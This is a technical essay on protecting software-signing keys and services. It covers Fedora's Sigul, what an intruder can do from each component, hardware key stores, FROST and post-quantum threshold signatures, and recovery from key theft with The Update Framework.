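Unlike a person, a program doesn't have to remember its passphrase, so it can use 40 random characters, which no thief with a copied database could guess. The weakest passphrase for a key will probably still belong to a human.

Encrypted system credentials make the stored passphrase harder to steal. Fedora uses them in the small program that forwards boot-file signing requests to Sigul, as Docs.rs' *Crate sigul_pesign_bridge* describes. An administrator types the passphrase once, and systemd, the program that starts services on most Linux systems, encrypts it into a file. The administrator also uses systemd to encrypt the private key that identifies the client to Sigul's bridge. The example reads that key from a file system held in memory, so the unencrypted key need never be written to disk. When the service starts, systemd decrypts both secrets and passes them to it.

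How much this helps depends on where systemd keeps its own encryption key. If it uses a TPM, a security chip in the computer, a copy of the disk won't reveal the passphrase. If it uses a key file on the same disk, a thief who copies the whole disk can decrypt the credentials. In both cases, an intruder with full control of the running machine can read the decrypted secrets or use the service to request signatures.

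The program's settings list the permitted pairs of signing key and certificate, and the program rejects requests for any other pair. By default, only members of one user group on the machine can send it files. A tampered-with build script can't switch to a more powerful key, but it can still submit a malicious boot loader for signing with its usual key.

Human signers' computers have a similar problem. The Fedora Project's *Sigul Client Setup* tells signers to choose a password for the database that stores their client certificate, and by default the set-up program saves it in a file in their home directory. Anyone who copies that directory can probably pose as the signer to the bridge. They would still need the passphrase for a signing key, so saving that passphrase on the same disk removes the benefit of two separate secrets.

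### Requiring a second person

If an attacker can get a malicious file signed by compromising one signer's machine or passphrase, a publisher could require two signers. Fedora's design page includes this among its defences against attacks on the client, but only as an open question about whether to wait for a request from two different users before acting. The client's manual lists no command for approving somebody else's request.

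Alice asks the server to sign a file with a certain digest. The server records her request and waits. Bob gets the file himself, computes its digest, and sends his own request. If both requests name the same digest and key, the server signs. An attacker who has taken over Alice's laptop would also need to take over Bob's or persuade him to approve. Bob has to get the file independently because if Alice sends him an altered copy, their digests will match and both of them will approve the wrong file.

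A two-person rule added to Sigul as it stands would be enforced only by the server program. One signer's passphrase would still decrypt P, so a stolen database would be no safer. To make the encryption require two people as well, the server could encrypt P under two passphrases, one inside the other, and store a copy for each pair of signers. Ten signers would need 45 copies. In the earlier example, where each passphrase had a 1% chance of being cracked, a thief would now need at least two of the 10, which lowers the chance of success from 9.6% to about 0.4%. This scheme would take more work whenever somebody joins or changes a passphrase. Methods for splitting a key into shares achieve the same result more neatly.

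Delay is the larger drawback. PyOxidizer's developers accepted it when they designed remote signing for their tool, which packages Python programs. Their *Remote Code Signing Design and Security Considerations* assumes that outside servers will try to trick signers into signing arbitrary content, so it requires the signer to take part at the time of each request instead of leaving a program running to answer them all. A build that finishes overnight has to wait until the signer is available.

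Fedora's automatic tools aren't set up to wait that long. In the example settings on Docs.rs, the boot-file program tries again if Sigul hasn't answered within 60 seconds and reports failure after 600 seconds. A second person would then have ten minutes to notice the request, check the file and respond. A longer limit would avoid the failures but leave builds queuing. At one minute per approval, 500 approvals would also take two people more than eight hours each.

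Two-person approval makes more sense for rare and powerful actions, such as enrolling a signer, importing a key or signing a new boot loader. These can usually wait a few hours, and a mistake in one can do lasting harm. Robosignatory could continue to sign routine packages with a separate key that can't sign anything else.

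## What can an attacker do from each part of the service?

How much an attacker can do to a signing service depends on which machine they have taken over. When Trmač asked for reviews of his design in 2008, its page on Fedora's wiki listed what an attacker could and couldn't do from most parts of the service. The table below builds on that list. The list doesn't treat the computer that stores the copied log as a target and includes little about evidence, so the last row and much of the last column are based on how the parts work.

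| What the attacker controls | What they can do | What they can't do | What evidence remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Client | Get any data signed with the keys its user may use; steal the user's certificate and passphrases | Obtain the signing key | Log entries on the bridge and signing server, under the real user's name |
| Bridge | Stop signing; read the outer part of Sigul's requests; send the signing server malformed data | Read passphrases, alter a request or pose as the signing server | The signing server's log and its copy |
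| Signing server | Capture passphrases as they arrive, then unlock keys; copy the encrypted key database; falsify its own log | Unlock a key that nobody uses, except by guessing a passphrase | Log entries already copied elsewhere, and the bridge's log |
| Network links | Interrupt signing; count messages and see their size | Read or change requests | Broken connections |
| Log store | Read, delete or forge the copied log | Request a signature or unlock a key | The original logs |

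### The client and the bridge

The client is probably the easiest part to break into, because it is either a signer's computer or a machine that handles files from many people. An attacker there can copy the certificate and its private key, capture the user passphrase when the signer enters it, and then send requests from another machine. Those requests would work because the bridge in Trmač's design accepts clients from anywhere on the internet, and the signing server receives the right name and passphrase.

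PyOxidizer's developers complain of the same exposure in common signing set-ups, where access to the key is always on and "anybody who can talk to the HSM can create a signature" (an HSM is a large hardware key store). They recommend limiting how long access lasts. Robosignatory can't easily do this because it has to sign builds at any hour.

Fedora's page lists two remedies, revoking the user's access and changing the passphrases. The order matters because if Alice changes her passphrase on a laptop that the attacker still controls, the attacker learns the new one as she types it. An administrator should remove her access first, and enrol her again only once she has a clean machine and a new certificate. If Alice was a key administrator, somebody should also check whether the attacker used her account to give anyone else access to the key, because that access would remain after hers was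 revoked.

An attacker on the bridge can hold up an urgent security update by not forwarding the signing request. In Sigul, they can also see which package a signer wants signed, which may reveal that a fix is coming before the project announces it. They can also skip the bridge's group membership check to let in a former signer whom an administrator removed only from the group. The signing server would still require a working passphrase, so administrators should remove departing signers from the group and also revoke their access to the key.

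The 2008 list omits the bridge's account on Koji, the build system. That account acts on behalf of signers, so an intruder on the bridge could presumably use it to do whatever Koji lets those signers do.

An intruder on Siguldry's bridge learns only about as much as someone listening on the network. PyOxidizer's remote signing design allows a similar leak, since a relay may observe the number of messages and the size of the encrypted data. The size of a request that contains only a digest reveals little, but a burst of requests might still show that a release is near.

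The bridge is more useful to an attacker as a route to the signing server, whose program has to process whatever the bridge sends it.

### When the signing server itself is compromised

Suppose an attacker gains full control of Sigul's signing server at 2 a.m. They copy the key database, but it contains only encrypted keys and wrapped passphrases, and they can't enrol themselves as a signer without the key passphrase. So they wait:

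1. At 2:07 a build finishes, and Robosignatory asks for a signature.
2. The encrypted session from the client ends on the signing server, so the user passphrase arrives there in readable form. The attacker copies it.
3. The attacker uses it to decrypt the key passphrase, and uses that to decrypt the signing key.
4. The server signs the build as usual. Robosignatory receives a valid signature and has no reason to report a problem.
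5. The attacker copies the signing key to their own computer and no longer needs the server.

A stronger passphrase doesn't help, because an attacker can copy 40 random characters as easily as a short word. Automation also makes the attack faster. If people signed every file by hand, the attacker might have to wait days for one of them to use the key.

Keys that nobody uses during the break-in stay encrypted. If the server holds 12 keys and signers use three before somebody notices the intruder, the attacker can still copy the database and try to guess the passphrases for the other nine. This protection depends on signers choosing a different passphrase for each key. If Robosignatory used one passphrase for all 12 keys, its first request would give the attacker all of them. Fedora could reduce the exposure further by removing the keys of discontinued releases from the server.

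Binding the stored secrets to a device doesn't prevent this attack if the signing key passes through the server's memory, because the attacker can have the attached device remove its layer of encryption, just as the server does.

The attacker still has to deliver a malicious file to users. Fedora's page notes that the server can't return altered data, because the client expects only a signature, and that publishing through Fedora would require a separate attack on its infrastructure. This is a weak limit, because an attacker who controls one mirror or one victim's connection can deliver the file without compromising Fedora's own repositories.

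An attacker can sometimes get a key without controlling the signing program. When a computer runs short of memory, it moves some of the contents to a part of the disk called swap, and an unlocked key could remain there after the signing process has ended. The 2008 design therefore encrypts swap. Another user on the same machine might also work out the key from side channels, such as small differences in how long each signature takes, so the signing server should have no other users and should ideally be a separate physical computer. The design leaves open whether the server could be a virtual machine, which would be risky on shared hardware because whoever controls the host can usually read the virtual machine's memory.

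### What a separate signing process changes

Siguldry's practice of unlocking keys in a separate process for each client connection helps against bugs that expose the memory of only one program.

In *Going Keyless Everywhere*, Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, compares two bugs that leaked memory from its servers. Heartbleed leaked memory from the web server, which held the private keys for customers' encrypted connections. Cloudbleed leaked memory from a separate program that processed web pages and held no such keys, so Cloudflare didn't have to replace its customers' certificates. The separation would not have protected the keys from another leak in the web server itself.

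The same reasoning applies to Siguldry. A memory leak in the main program shouldn't expose a key that another process has unlocked, and a process that serves one client shouldn't contain another client's secrets. But if users' passphrases pass through the main program on their way to the signing process, an attacker who controls the main program can still collect them.

A separate process does not protect keys if the attacker controls the whole operating system. The attacker can read the memory of every process, or replace the signing program with one that records each passphrase. Starting a fresh process for each connection does not help if it runs the attacker's program. A build machine that stays connected all day might also keep a key unlocked all day, so clients should disconnect when they finish.

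Running processes under different accounts separates them better. GNU Taler's *DD 10*, a design document for an electronic payment system, puts signing keys in two helper processes with their own user ID. The web-facing program reaches them through a Unix socket that only the owner and one group can send to. The operating system normally prevents a program from reading the memory of one running under another account, so someone who hijacks the web-facing program can't simply read the keys, but they can still ask the helpers to sign.

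*Signstar*, Arch Linux's list of requirements for its signing service, requires a sandbox that restricts which operating-system functions the signing process may call. This makes it harder for an attacker to use a bug in that process to take control of the machine. But signing a malicious package uses the same functions as signing a good one, so the sandbox won't prevent it.

### 360 signatures or an unlimited number

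Suppose an attacker hijacks a client and requests one signature a minute for six hours, until an administrator removes the account. The attacker gets 360 signatures, and the signing server logs each one. If the attacker had stolen the key instead, removing the account would not have stopped them. A computer making 100 signatures a second would produce 2.16 million in the same six hours, without any appearing in the publisher's logs, and could continue for as long as users trusted the key.

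Having a server take part in every signature makes it possible to stop the attacker this quickly. *Experimenting with Server Aided Signatures* (Ding, 2017) proposes such a method for small devices with little computing power. Its aims include quickly withdrawing a device's ability to sign and limiting the damage from a compromise. The paper notes that users may not be able to reach a certification authority immediately after a compromise, for example on an unreliable wireless network. The server can cut off a signer without contacting anyone else.

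The publisher then has to work out which signatures were the attacker's. The hijacked client may have continued its normal work, so its log might contain 600 entries, all under the same name. If the log gives the digest of each signed file, investigators can compare them with the build system's records. Suppose 240 match genuine builds and 360 don't. The publisher can distribute a list of the 360 bad digests (11,520 bytes, at 32 bytes each), and users' machines can refuse those files. If the log recorded only names and times, the publisher would have to treat all 600 files as suspect.

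This comparison fails if the attacker tampered with a file before the build system recorded its digest. The malicious file would then match the records and look like one of the 240. Investigators would have to rebuild the suspect packages from source, or find the tampering some other way.

All 360 signatures remain mathematically valid, because removing a client doesn't affect how signatures are verified. A machine that never receives the list of bad digests will accept the files for as long as it trusts the key. The list doesn't have to grow, because changing even one byte of those files would require a new signature, but after key theft the publisher can't compile a complete list.

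### Limiting what a hijacked client can sign

A publisher can limit the damage from misuse by giving each client access to as few keys as possible. If a hijacked client can use only the package key for one release, the attacker can't use that client to sign a boot loader or packages for another release. This works only if users' machines apply the same restriction, because narrow permissions on the server make little difference if a machine accepts the package key for everything.

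A quota of 20 signatures an hour would limit the attacker to 120 in six hours instead of 360. But one may be enough, and a low quota would also block honest work whenever a project rebuilt many packages at once. It makes more sense to set a generous hard limit and a much lower threshold that alerts somebody. The signing server should count the signatures, because an attacker can bypass a limit on a client or bridge they control. The bridge in the 2008 design takes competing clients in turn, but this doesn't work as a quota, because a hijacked client could use the service's full capacity at night, when no other client is waiting.

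Faster detection would reduce the damage more. At one request a minute, an attacker gets 10 signatures if somebody cuts them off after 10 minutes. To react that quickly, a publisher needs a program that checks each new log entry against the build records as soon as the entry arrives and raises an alarm at the first signature with no matching build. A log that people read only after a complaint helps with cleanup but won't shorten the attack.

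Arch Linux's requirements include a simple log of the user, the hash of the input and the date. The log should also include the key's name if the service holds more than one key. Sigul's log is copied to another computer as it grows, so deleting the original doesn't remove the entries already copied. But after breaking in, an intruder controls what the server sends. Investigators can compare the copied log with the bridge's log to find requests that appear in only one of them. This comparison won't reveal signatures that the intruder makes on the server without a request.

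An attacker who controls both the signing server and the log computer can erase most of the history. Different people should therefore administer the two machines, and the server's account on the log computer should be able to add entries but not delete them. A stricter service could refuse to release a signature until the log computer had confirmed the entry. This would prevent an attacker from hiding requests by disconnecting the log computer, but a fault on that computer would stop all signing.

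With a typed request, such as "sign this package", the server can check that the data has a package's structure and refuse anything else. Trmač left out raw key operations, and Arch Linux requires that its service can only sign artefacts. These restrictions prevent an attacker from using a package-signing account to produce another kind of signature, provided the server can tell the kinds apart, but they don't stop the attacker from submitting a malicious package in the correct format.

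### Signing a digest without seeing the file

A server that receives only a digest can't tell them apart. In the thread that Gompa began, Suchý gave another reason for choosing obs-signd over Sigul for Copr. He found it painful that Sigul had to receive each whole file and send it back, since some packages were several hundred megabytes. Obs-signd was fast, he said, because it received only a checksum. But he also thought Sigul's method kept good track of which files the service had signed.

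A 32-byte digest is also safer for the server to receive than a whole package, because it leaves an attacker almost no room to hide anything that could exploit the server's program. A package has a complicated internal structure, and the code that reads it may have bugs. Even a server that receives the whole package can confirm that the package is well formed without noticing a back door in the program inside.

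Siguldry's server has to rely on the client's description of the file. According to its documentation, Siguldry leaves details such as extracting package headers to the application that contains the client. A hijacked client can therefore show its user one file and send the server the digest of another. The server's log will record that digest, but the malicious file may exist only on the attacker's computer, and investigators can't reconstruct it from the digest.

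An OpenPGP signature covers the file together with extra fields, including the stated time of signing, so the digest that the server receives isn't the file's ordinary SHA-256 digest. Investigators who have a suspicious file and its signature can recompute the combined digest and search for it in the log. But they can't directly match the log against a build system's list of ordinary digests, so the comparison that separated the 360 bad files from the 240 good ones would need extra information. A hijacked client that fills in the extra fields can also backdate a signature, and then only the server's log shows when the server made it.

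For packages, the server could receive just the header. The verification output that Milnes prints for a Fedora package shows that the signature covers the header, with separate digests for the header and the payload (the packaged files). A header is usually much smaller than the full package and includes the package's name and version, so the server could still check and log these.

A manifest would allow the same trade-off for very large releases. Sending a 300 GB checkpoint to the signing server would take at least 40 minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, but its manifest might be only a few kilobytes. The server could check every digest in the manifest against the build system's records before signing. It would need a little code to read the manifest, and the publisher would have to protect those records as carefully as the right to sign. This seems better than accepting a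 bare digest, because a hijacked client could not get a file signed unless the build system had recorded it.

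## What do hardware key stores and split keys add?

Comparing requests with build records limits what a hijacked client can get signed, but it doesn't stop an intruder on the signing server from copying a key from memory as soon as a request unlocks it. To guard against this, a publisher can keep the key inside a device that makes the signatures itself, or divide it among several machines so that none has all of it.

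### Keeping the key inside a device

A program that signs with a hardware key store never receives the private half of the key. It uses PKCS#11 to make the device generate a key pair and mark the private half as non-extractable. The device returns the public half and a handle, a number that refers to the private half. To sign, the program logs in, sends the handle and a digest, and gets back a signature. The device has no command that returns a non-extractable key in readable form.

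Publishers can choose between a large device of their own (an HSM), a small token, and a cloud service that runs HSMs for its customers:

| | HSM | Small token | Cloud key service |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Login | PINs or smart cards, sometimes from several operators | A PIN, and optionally a touch | The provider's account system |
| Audit record | Usually the device's own log | Usually none, so the computer has to keep one | The provider's log of requests |
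| Backup | An encrypted copy that another of the owner's HSMs can open | None, if the token generated the key | Copies inside the provider's own HSMs |

Backing up a key held in hardware is awkward because the device is designed to keep the key from being copied. With an HSM, the cards or passphrases that authorise a backup need as much protection as the key itself. An owner of small tokens can generate a key on a computer and load it onto two of them, but then the computer has held the whole key. It is safer to have each token generate its own key and to publish both public keys.

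The Rust Project, which develops a programming language, gives YubiKey hardware tokens to members who need access to its critical systems. The protection depends heavily on the settings, so members must change the default PIN, generate the key on the token, and set the token to require a touch for every use. The token can then produce an attestation certificate, which lets others check, through a chain of certificates ending at the manufacturer, that a genuine token generated the key. Tokens also need correctly working firmware to keep their keys from being extracted, and the project accepts only version 5.7.4 or newer because of published security advisories.

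Requiring a touch stops malware from signing while the owner is away. But a YubiKey has no screen, so the owner can't see which digest they are approving, and malware can swap in its own. A touch requirement also doesn't suit Robosignatory, which signs builds with nobody present.

*Building a Robust Code Signing Infrastructure with AWS KMS* describes a cloud set-up for signing Linux kernels and modules. An HSM at Amazon generates the key and makes every signature. The build machine accepts no incoming connections, and its account role has permission to call Amazon's signing command, `kms:Sign`. An attacker who fully compromises this machine can't get the key but can use the role to have their own digests signed, so the document is wrong to claim that the attacker "gets nothing". Amazon logs who made each call and from where, and a small program publishes every digest and signature. To spot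 unauthorised signatures, someone still has to compare the published list with the builds that should have happened.

An intruder on a signing server with an HSM attached therefore can't steal the key, but can misuse it by requesting signatures until somebody cuts them off, like the attacker who got 360 signatures in six hours. The intruder may be able to hide these requests from the server's log, so a log inside the HSM is worth having.

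### The rule for code-signing certificates

Since 1 June 2023, publishers that buy a code-signing certificate have had to generate and store its private key in hardware certified to at least FIPS 140-2 Level 2, a US government standard, or Common Criteria EAL 4+, an international one. The CA/Browser Forum, an association of certification authorities and software makers, sets this requirement. Entrust's *CA/Browser Forum Updates Requirements for Code Signing Certificate Private Keys* (2022) explains that publishers could previously generate the key for an ordinary certificate in software, which made it easy to copy.

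The CA/Browser Forum ballot (2022) also allows cloud services that use such hardware, and requires certification authorities to verify where the key is. The Forum's *Baseline Requirements for the Issuance and Management of Code Signing* had already required signing services to use certified hardware from June 2021 for extended validation certificates, which involve stricter identity checks.

Certified hardware still signs for anyone who has the login. The rule also doesn't cover keys that publishers distribute themselves, such as Fedora's OpenPGP release keys or a key an AI developer posts on its website.

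### Dividing a secret into shares

A key in one device is still exposed to a flaw in that device or to one dishonest administrator. Secret sharing divides a key so that a set number of people can recover it together, but any smaller group learns nothing about it. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (RFC 9591; Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) uses Shamir secret sharing.

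It works with very large numbers, but a small example shows the idea. Calculate modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. The secret is 7, and any two of three people should be able to recover it. Pick a random slope, say 3, and draw the line f(x) = 7 + 3x. Each person gets one point on the line:

- f(1) = 10
- f(2) = 13, which is 2 modulo 11
- f(3) = 16, which is 5 modulo 11

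The secret is the line's value at zero. Two points determine a line, so any two people can combine their points to find the secret. One point alone doesn't narrow it down, because each of the 11 possible secrets matches exactly one line through that point.

To recover the secret, holders multiply each share by a coefficient and add the results. The coefficients depend only on which holders take part. For holders 1 and 3, they are 3/(3 − 1) and 1/(1 − 3), which come to 7 and 5 modulo 11. (Dividing by 2 is the same as multiplying by 6, because 2 × 6 = 12, which is 1 modulo 11.) The sum is 7·10 + 5·5 = 95, which is 7 modulo 11, so the secret is 7. A scheme that needs three holders uses a parabola instead of a line, and higher thresholds use polynomials of higher degree.

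Splitting a key into shares that must be recombined before use is suitable for backups but not for daily signing, because recombining them puts the whole key on one machine, where an intruder who already has access can copy it.

### Signing without assembling the key

A threshold signature avoids this step. Each holder uses their share to calculate part of the signature, and only these parts are combined. Schnorr signatures, the family that includes Ed25519, suit this well because their main equation uses only addition and multiplication. From here on, x stands for the key, k for the one-off secret number and c for the hash, so the Ed25519 equation S = r + ks becomes z = k + cx, with R = kB.

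In a simplified threshold version, holder i has a share x_i, a coefficient λ_i and a one-off number k_i, and returns:

z_i = k_i + c·λ_i·x_i

Adding these gives the sum of the k_i plus c times the sum of the λ_i·x_i. The last sum is the secret key x, so the total has the form k + cx, an ordinary signature. Suppose holders 1 and 3 from the example pick 4 and 9, and c is 2. Holder 1 returns 4 + 2·7·10 = 144, which is 1 modulo 11. Holder 3 returns 9 + 2·5·5 = 59, which is 4. The total is 5. Someone with the whole key, 7, and the one-off number 4 + 9 = 13 would get 13 + 2·7 = 27, which is also 5.

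FROST turns this into a secure protocol with two rounds. A coordinator passes messages between the holders but needs no secrets:

1. Each holder picks two one-off secret numbers, d_i and e_i, and sends the coordinator the points D_i = d_i·B and E_i = e_i·B.
2. The coordinator sends every holder the message and the full list of points.
3. Each holder computes a binding factor, ρ_i, for everyone taking part, by hashing the group's public key, the message, the full list and that person's number. They add up all the D_i + ρ_i·E_i to get R, and hash R with the public key and the message to get c.
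4. Each holder returns z_i = d_i + ρ_i·e_i + c·λ_i·x_i.
5. The coordinator adds these up and checks the resulting signature before publishing it.

The binding factors prevent a forgery that worked against earlier schemes. In those schemes, a dishonest holder could open many signing sessions at once, see the honest holders' points, and then choose their own points so that answers from different sessions combined into a signature on a message nobody had approved. Because changing the message or any point changes every holder's binding factor, answers from different sessions can no longer be combined this way.

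Holders must never reuse the one-off numbers. In the simplified scheme, suppose holder 1 used 4 again when c was 5. The answer would be 4 + 5·7·10 = 354, which is 2 modulo 11. Subtracting the earlier answer removes the 4 and leaves 1 = 3·7·x_1, so anyone who saw both answers could work out that the share is 10. Ordinary Ed25519 derives its one-off number from the key and the message, but Connolly and colleagues warn that doing this in FROST would let an attacker recover the key. A holder's machine also has to store its numbers between the rounds, so restoring it from a snapshot at the wrong moment could make it reuse them.

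RFC 9591 describes a trusted dealer who creates the shares by generating the key and splitting it, and who must then delete the key, so one machine briefly holds the whole key. The holders can avoid this by generating the key jointly, but RFC 9591 doesn't specify a method. A publisher that wants to split an existing key still needs a dealer and has to destroy every older copy.

FROST enforces the two-person rule mathematically. Requiring any two of ten signers takes ten key shares, whereas Sigul's method would need 45 doubly encrypted copies of the key. But FROST prevents misuse only if the holders check what they sign. If three servers automatically sign whatever the coordinator sends, a hijacked client can get a signature as easily as before. Connolly and colleagues recommend that each holder validate the message, which FROST sends in full rather than as a digest. This is practical for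 a small manifest but not for a 300 GB checkpoint. The servers should also have different administrators, because one person with access to all of them could collect the shares.

### Threshold signatures or several ordinary ones

A publisher could get much of this protection more simply by giving three people separate keys and telling users to require two valid signatures. This approach uses older mathematics and lets each signer work independently.

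Existing software that checks Ed25519 signatures will accept one made with FROST. With separate signatures, users need software that holds all three public keys and checks for valid signatures from at least two. If the software accepts a signature from any one key, the extra keys make forgery easier. For example, if a thief has a 1% chance of stealing each key, independently of the others, the chance of stealing at least one of the three is about 3%, while the chance of stealing at least two is about 0.03%.

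Separate signatures are better for accountability because anyone can see whose keys made them, while a FROST signature looks the same whichever holders took part. The coordinator can find out which holder's bad answer spoiled a signature by checking each answer against a public value for that holder's share. But users never see these answers, so the publisher has to keep its own record of who took part.

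If one of three keys or shares is lost, the other two holders can still sign. To replace a lost ordinary key, the publisher has to get every user's software to accept a new one. It can replace a lost share without telling users, but RFC 9591 gives no procedure for replacing shares. In the example, holders 1 and 3 could recreate holder 2's share by averaging their own: (10 + 5)/2 is 2 modulo 11. But whoever did the sum would have two shares and could work out the key. Cryptographers have designed protocols that avoid this, and a publisher should choose one before it loses a share.

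If a share is stolen, the holders can replace all the shares by adding a random line that passes through zero, such as 4x, to the original line. The shares change from 10, 2 and 5 to 3, 10 and 6, but the secret is still 7. A thief who has the old share 10 and later steals the new share 6 gets 7·10 + 5·6 = 100, which is 1 modulo 11, not 7. Everyone has to delete their old shares, including copies in backups, because two old shares still reveal the key.

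Separate signatures seem the better choice for a publisher that controls the software its users run, because they are easier to understand and investigate. FROST makes more sense when users check signatures with standard tools that the publisher can't change.

### Threshold signing after quantum computers

A large enough quantum computer could work out RSA, Ed25519 and FROST private keys from their public keys. NIST has standardised replacements, including ML-DSA, but their keys are much harder to split. *Thresholding Post-Quantum Signatures* (De Sclavis, Nardelli and Pedicini, 2026) found few post-quantum threshold schemes, and these are often less practical because of large keys, large signatures or slow signing. Keys for signatures built only from hash functions are especially hard to split because these schemes lack the simple addition that FROST relies on.

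ML-DSA's main equation resembles Schnorr's, but the numbers in the result have to be small. If an attempt fails certain size checks, the signer discards it, partly because it could reveal something about the key, and tries again. One signer can do this privately, but a group has to agree to discard an attempt without any member seeing it.

Two designs for the 2026 USENIX Security conference solve this and produce signatures that standard ML-DSA software accepts. In *Efficient Threshold ML-DSA*, Celi, del Pino and colleagues give each holder several small shares and let each holder reject their own part of a signing attempt. Their scheme, Mithril, supports up to six holders. Each sends between 21 and 1,050 kB per signature on average, and an attempt takes less than a second even between continents. *Quorus*, by Bienstock, de Castro and colleagues, supports any number of holders but assumes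 that most are honest. By Celi and colleagues' count, five holders using Quorus need either 23 rounds and 1.5 MB each or 79 rounds and about 0.7 MB each, plus preparation. Celi and colleagues have a competing design, but Kao (2026), who proposes a third design in *TALUS*, also describes earlier schemes as trading the number of rounds against the number of holders.

This overhead would be a minor problem for a publisher with three signing servers. At 1,050 kB each, 500 signatures would take about 525 MB of traffic per server. The schemes' newness is a bigger problem, because few people outside the teams that designed them have had time to try to break them.

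NIST began a public review of threshold schemes this year. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) asks for specifications, open-source code and test results to support later recommendations, not to choose a standard immediately. NIST lists 60 preview proposals, including FROST, Mithril, Quorus and TALUS, but has not yet set deadlines for full submissions. The Mithril and TALUS teams say patents may apply, which could deter open-source projects.

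Companies are already promoting products. Lapiha (2026), in *Introducing Pebble*, says an extension to Silence Laboratories' scheme can tie the identities of the signing group to a standard ML-DSA signature. That would help with accountability, but the claim comes from the vendor itself.

A publisher that wants post-quantum release signatures now would probably do better with separate ML-DSA keys in separate HSMs than with a threshold scheme, if its users' software can require more than one signature. If the software can't, one ML-DSA key in an HSM, with strict checks on signing requests, seems safer than a threshold scheme that has had little review.

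## How do users recover when a signing key is stolen?

Putting a key in an HSM or splitting it makes theft harder, but a publisher still needs a plan in case somebody steals it. The publisher then has to tell users to stop trusting the old key and which new key to trust, and users need a reason to believe that message. If the stolen key is the only one they trust, the thief can sign a similar message that looks just as valid.

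In August 2008, somebody broke into the server on which Fedora staff typed the passphrase for the package-signing key. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) recounts that Fedora then sent users a new key in a package signed with the old one. If the intruder had obtained the old key, they could have sent out their own replacement the same way. At about the same time, an intruder got one of Red Hat's systems to sign malicious versions of OpenSSH, a remote login program. Red Hat believed that its hardware had prevented theft of the key, but it had no secure way to make users' machines reject the malicious packages.

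To avoid this, the publisher can give users' machines a root key before any theft happens. ENISA (2026), the EU's cybersecurity agency, describes a simple version for a thermostat in a draft advisory. The manufacturer installs the public half of the root key at the factory and keeps the private half offline. A second key signs the updates. If somebody steals the second key, the manufacturer uses the root key to authorise a replacement.

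The authorisation should carry a version number, and the thermostat should store the highest number it has received. Otherwise the thief could replay the old authorisation and bring the stolen key back into use. Even then, the thief can install anything on a thermostat that hasn't yet received the new authorisation. For products that need more protection, ENISA recommends considering designs that divide the work among several keys.

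### Four roles in The Update Framework

The best known of these designs is The Update Framework (TUF), which grew out of the updater for Tor, a program for anonymous browsing. Samuel and colleagues, who include its designers, argue that an updater has to check whether a file is genuine, whether it is current, and whether the files it receives belong together. TUF divides these jobs among four roles, each with its own keys. The lifetimes below are made up for the examples that follow.

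| Role | What its keys sign | Where the keys should be | Lifetime of each signed file |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Root | The list of trusted keys for all four roles | Offline | 2 years |
| Targets | The list of release files, with the size and digest of each | Offline | 30 days |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets list | Offline if possible | 7 days |
| Timestamp | The version number and digest of the current snapshot | Online, because a program signs a new file every day | 1 day |

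The root file also sets a threshold for each role, the number of different keys that must sign. Each key produces its own ordinary signature, so TUF doesn't need a scheme like FROST. Samuel and colleagues recommend thresholds for the root and targets roles and think two keys out of two can be enough for a small project. Two out of three seems safer, because the project could still sign after losing one key.

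To fetch a release, the updater on a user's machine works through the roles in order:

1. It looks for a newer root file, to learn which keys to trust.
2. It downloads the timestamp file, which identifies the current snapshot.
3. It downloads that snapshot, which identifies the current targets list.
4. It downloads that list and looks up the file the user wants.
5. It downloads the file and compares its size and digest with the list.

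At each step, the updater checks the signatures and refuses any signed file older than the one it already has. It also refuses expired files, though among root files it checks the expiry date of only the latest.

TUF's targets keys sign a list of files, not the files themselves, so the publisher can withdraw a bad file by signing a new list without it. If Red Hat's updater had used TUF in 2008, Red Hat could have removed the malicious OpenSSH packages from its list without replacing any key.

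### Theft of the timestamp key

Suppose the publisher signs snapshot 41 on 1 March, and it expires on 8 March. On 2 March a thief copies the timestamp key. On 3 March the publisher fixes a serious vulnerability and signs snapshot 42. The thief runs a mirror that some users download from, and every day signs a new timestamp file that still points to snapshot 41. Those users' updaters accept the timestamp as valid and report no new updates.

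This is a freeze attack. It ends on 8 March, when snapshot 41 expires and the updaters stop and report a problem. Without the timestamp key, the thief could only have replayed an old timestamp file for up to a day. The thief can't make users install a malicious file, and an updater that has already received snapshot 41 won't go back to 40.

The thief can also sign a timestamp file with a very high version number. An updater that accepts it will later refuse the publisher's genuine files because their numbers are lower. TUF's designers call this a fast-forward attack.

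The holders of the root keys repair both kinds of damage by signing a new root file that lists a different timestamp key. When an updater detects the change, it deletes its stored timestamp and snapshot files, which removes the inflated number. The thief's mirror can withhold the new root file, but updaters that use the mirror still stop when snapshot 41 expires.

A thief who also stole the snapshot key could present combinations of targets lists that never existed together. For example, if different lists cover a program and a library it depends on, the thief could offer the current program with an old, vulnerable version of the library.

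### Theft of the targets keys

A thief with enough targets keys to meet the threshold can sign a list containing a malicious file. Samuel and colleagues argue that this poses no immediate danger, because updaters accept only the list that the current snapshot identifies, and the thief can't sign a snapshot.

This protection is weaker if the snapshot and timestamp keys are on the same online server, since a single break-in would give the thief both. A thief who can upload the forged list to the publisher's repository might not even need to copy those keys, because the automatic signing program may include the list in the next snapshot. The publisher should therefore treat the targets keys as the main defence against malicious files and keep them offline, held by different people.

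A change to TUF since 2010 has also created a weakness. In the original design, the snapshot contained a digest of each targets list. To keep the snapshot small, the current specification requires only each list's version number. If the publisher leaves out the optional digest, a thief who has the targets keys and controls a mirror can forge a list with the expected version number. An updater that hasn't yet fetched the genuine list will accept the forgery, even though the thief has neither of the other keys. A publisher should include the digests unless they would make the snapshot too large.

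The repair again starts with the root keys. Their holders sign a root file that lists new targets keys, and the holders of the new targets keys sign a clean list of files. If the thief also had the online keys, the publisher has to replace those too. These steps don't clean a machine that has already run the malicious file, since the attacker may have disabled its updater.

### Theft of the root keys

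If the threshold is two out of three and a thief steals one root key, the holders of the other two can sign a new root file without the stolen one. Updaters accept a new root file only if it has enough signatures from the old set of keys and enough from the new set. For example, if version 1 requires two keys and version 2 requires three, the version 2 file needs two signatures from the old set and three from the new one. A key that belongs to both sets can count towards both.

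A machine that has been switched off for years can catch up by fetching every root file it missed, one at a time. If it has version 3 and the publisher is now on version 9, it fetches six files and checks each against the one before. It checks the expiry date only on the last file.

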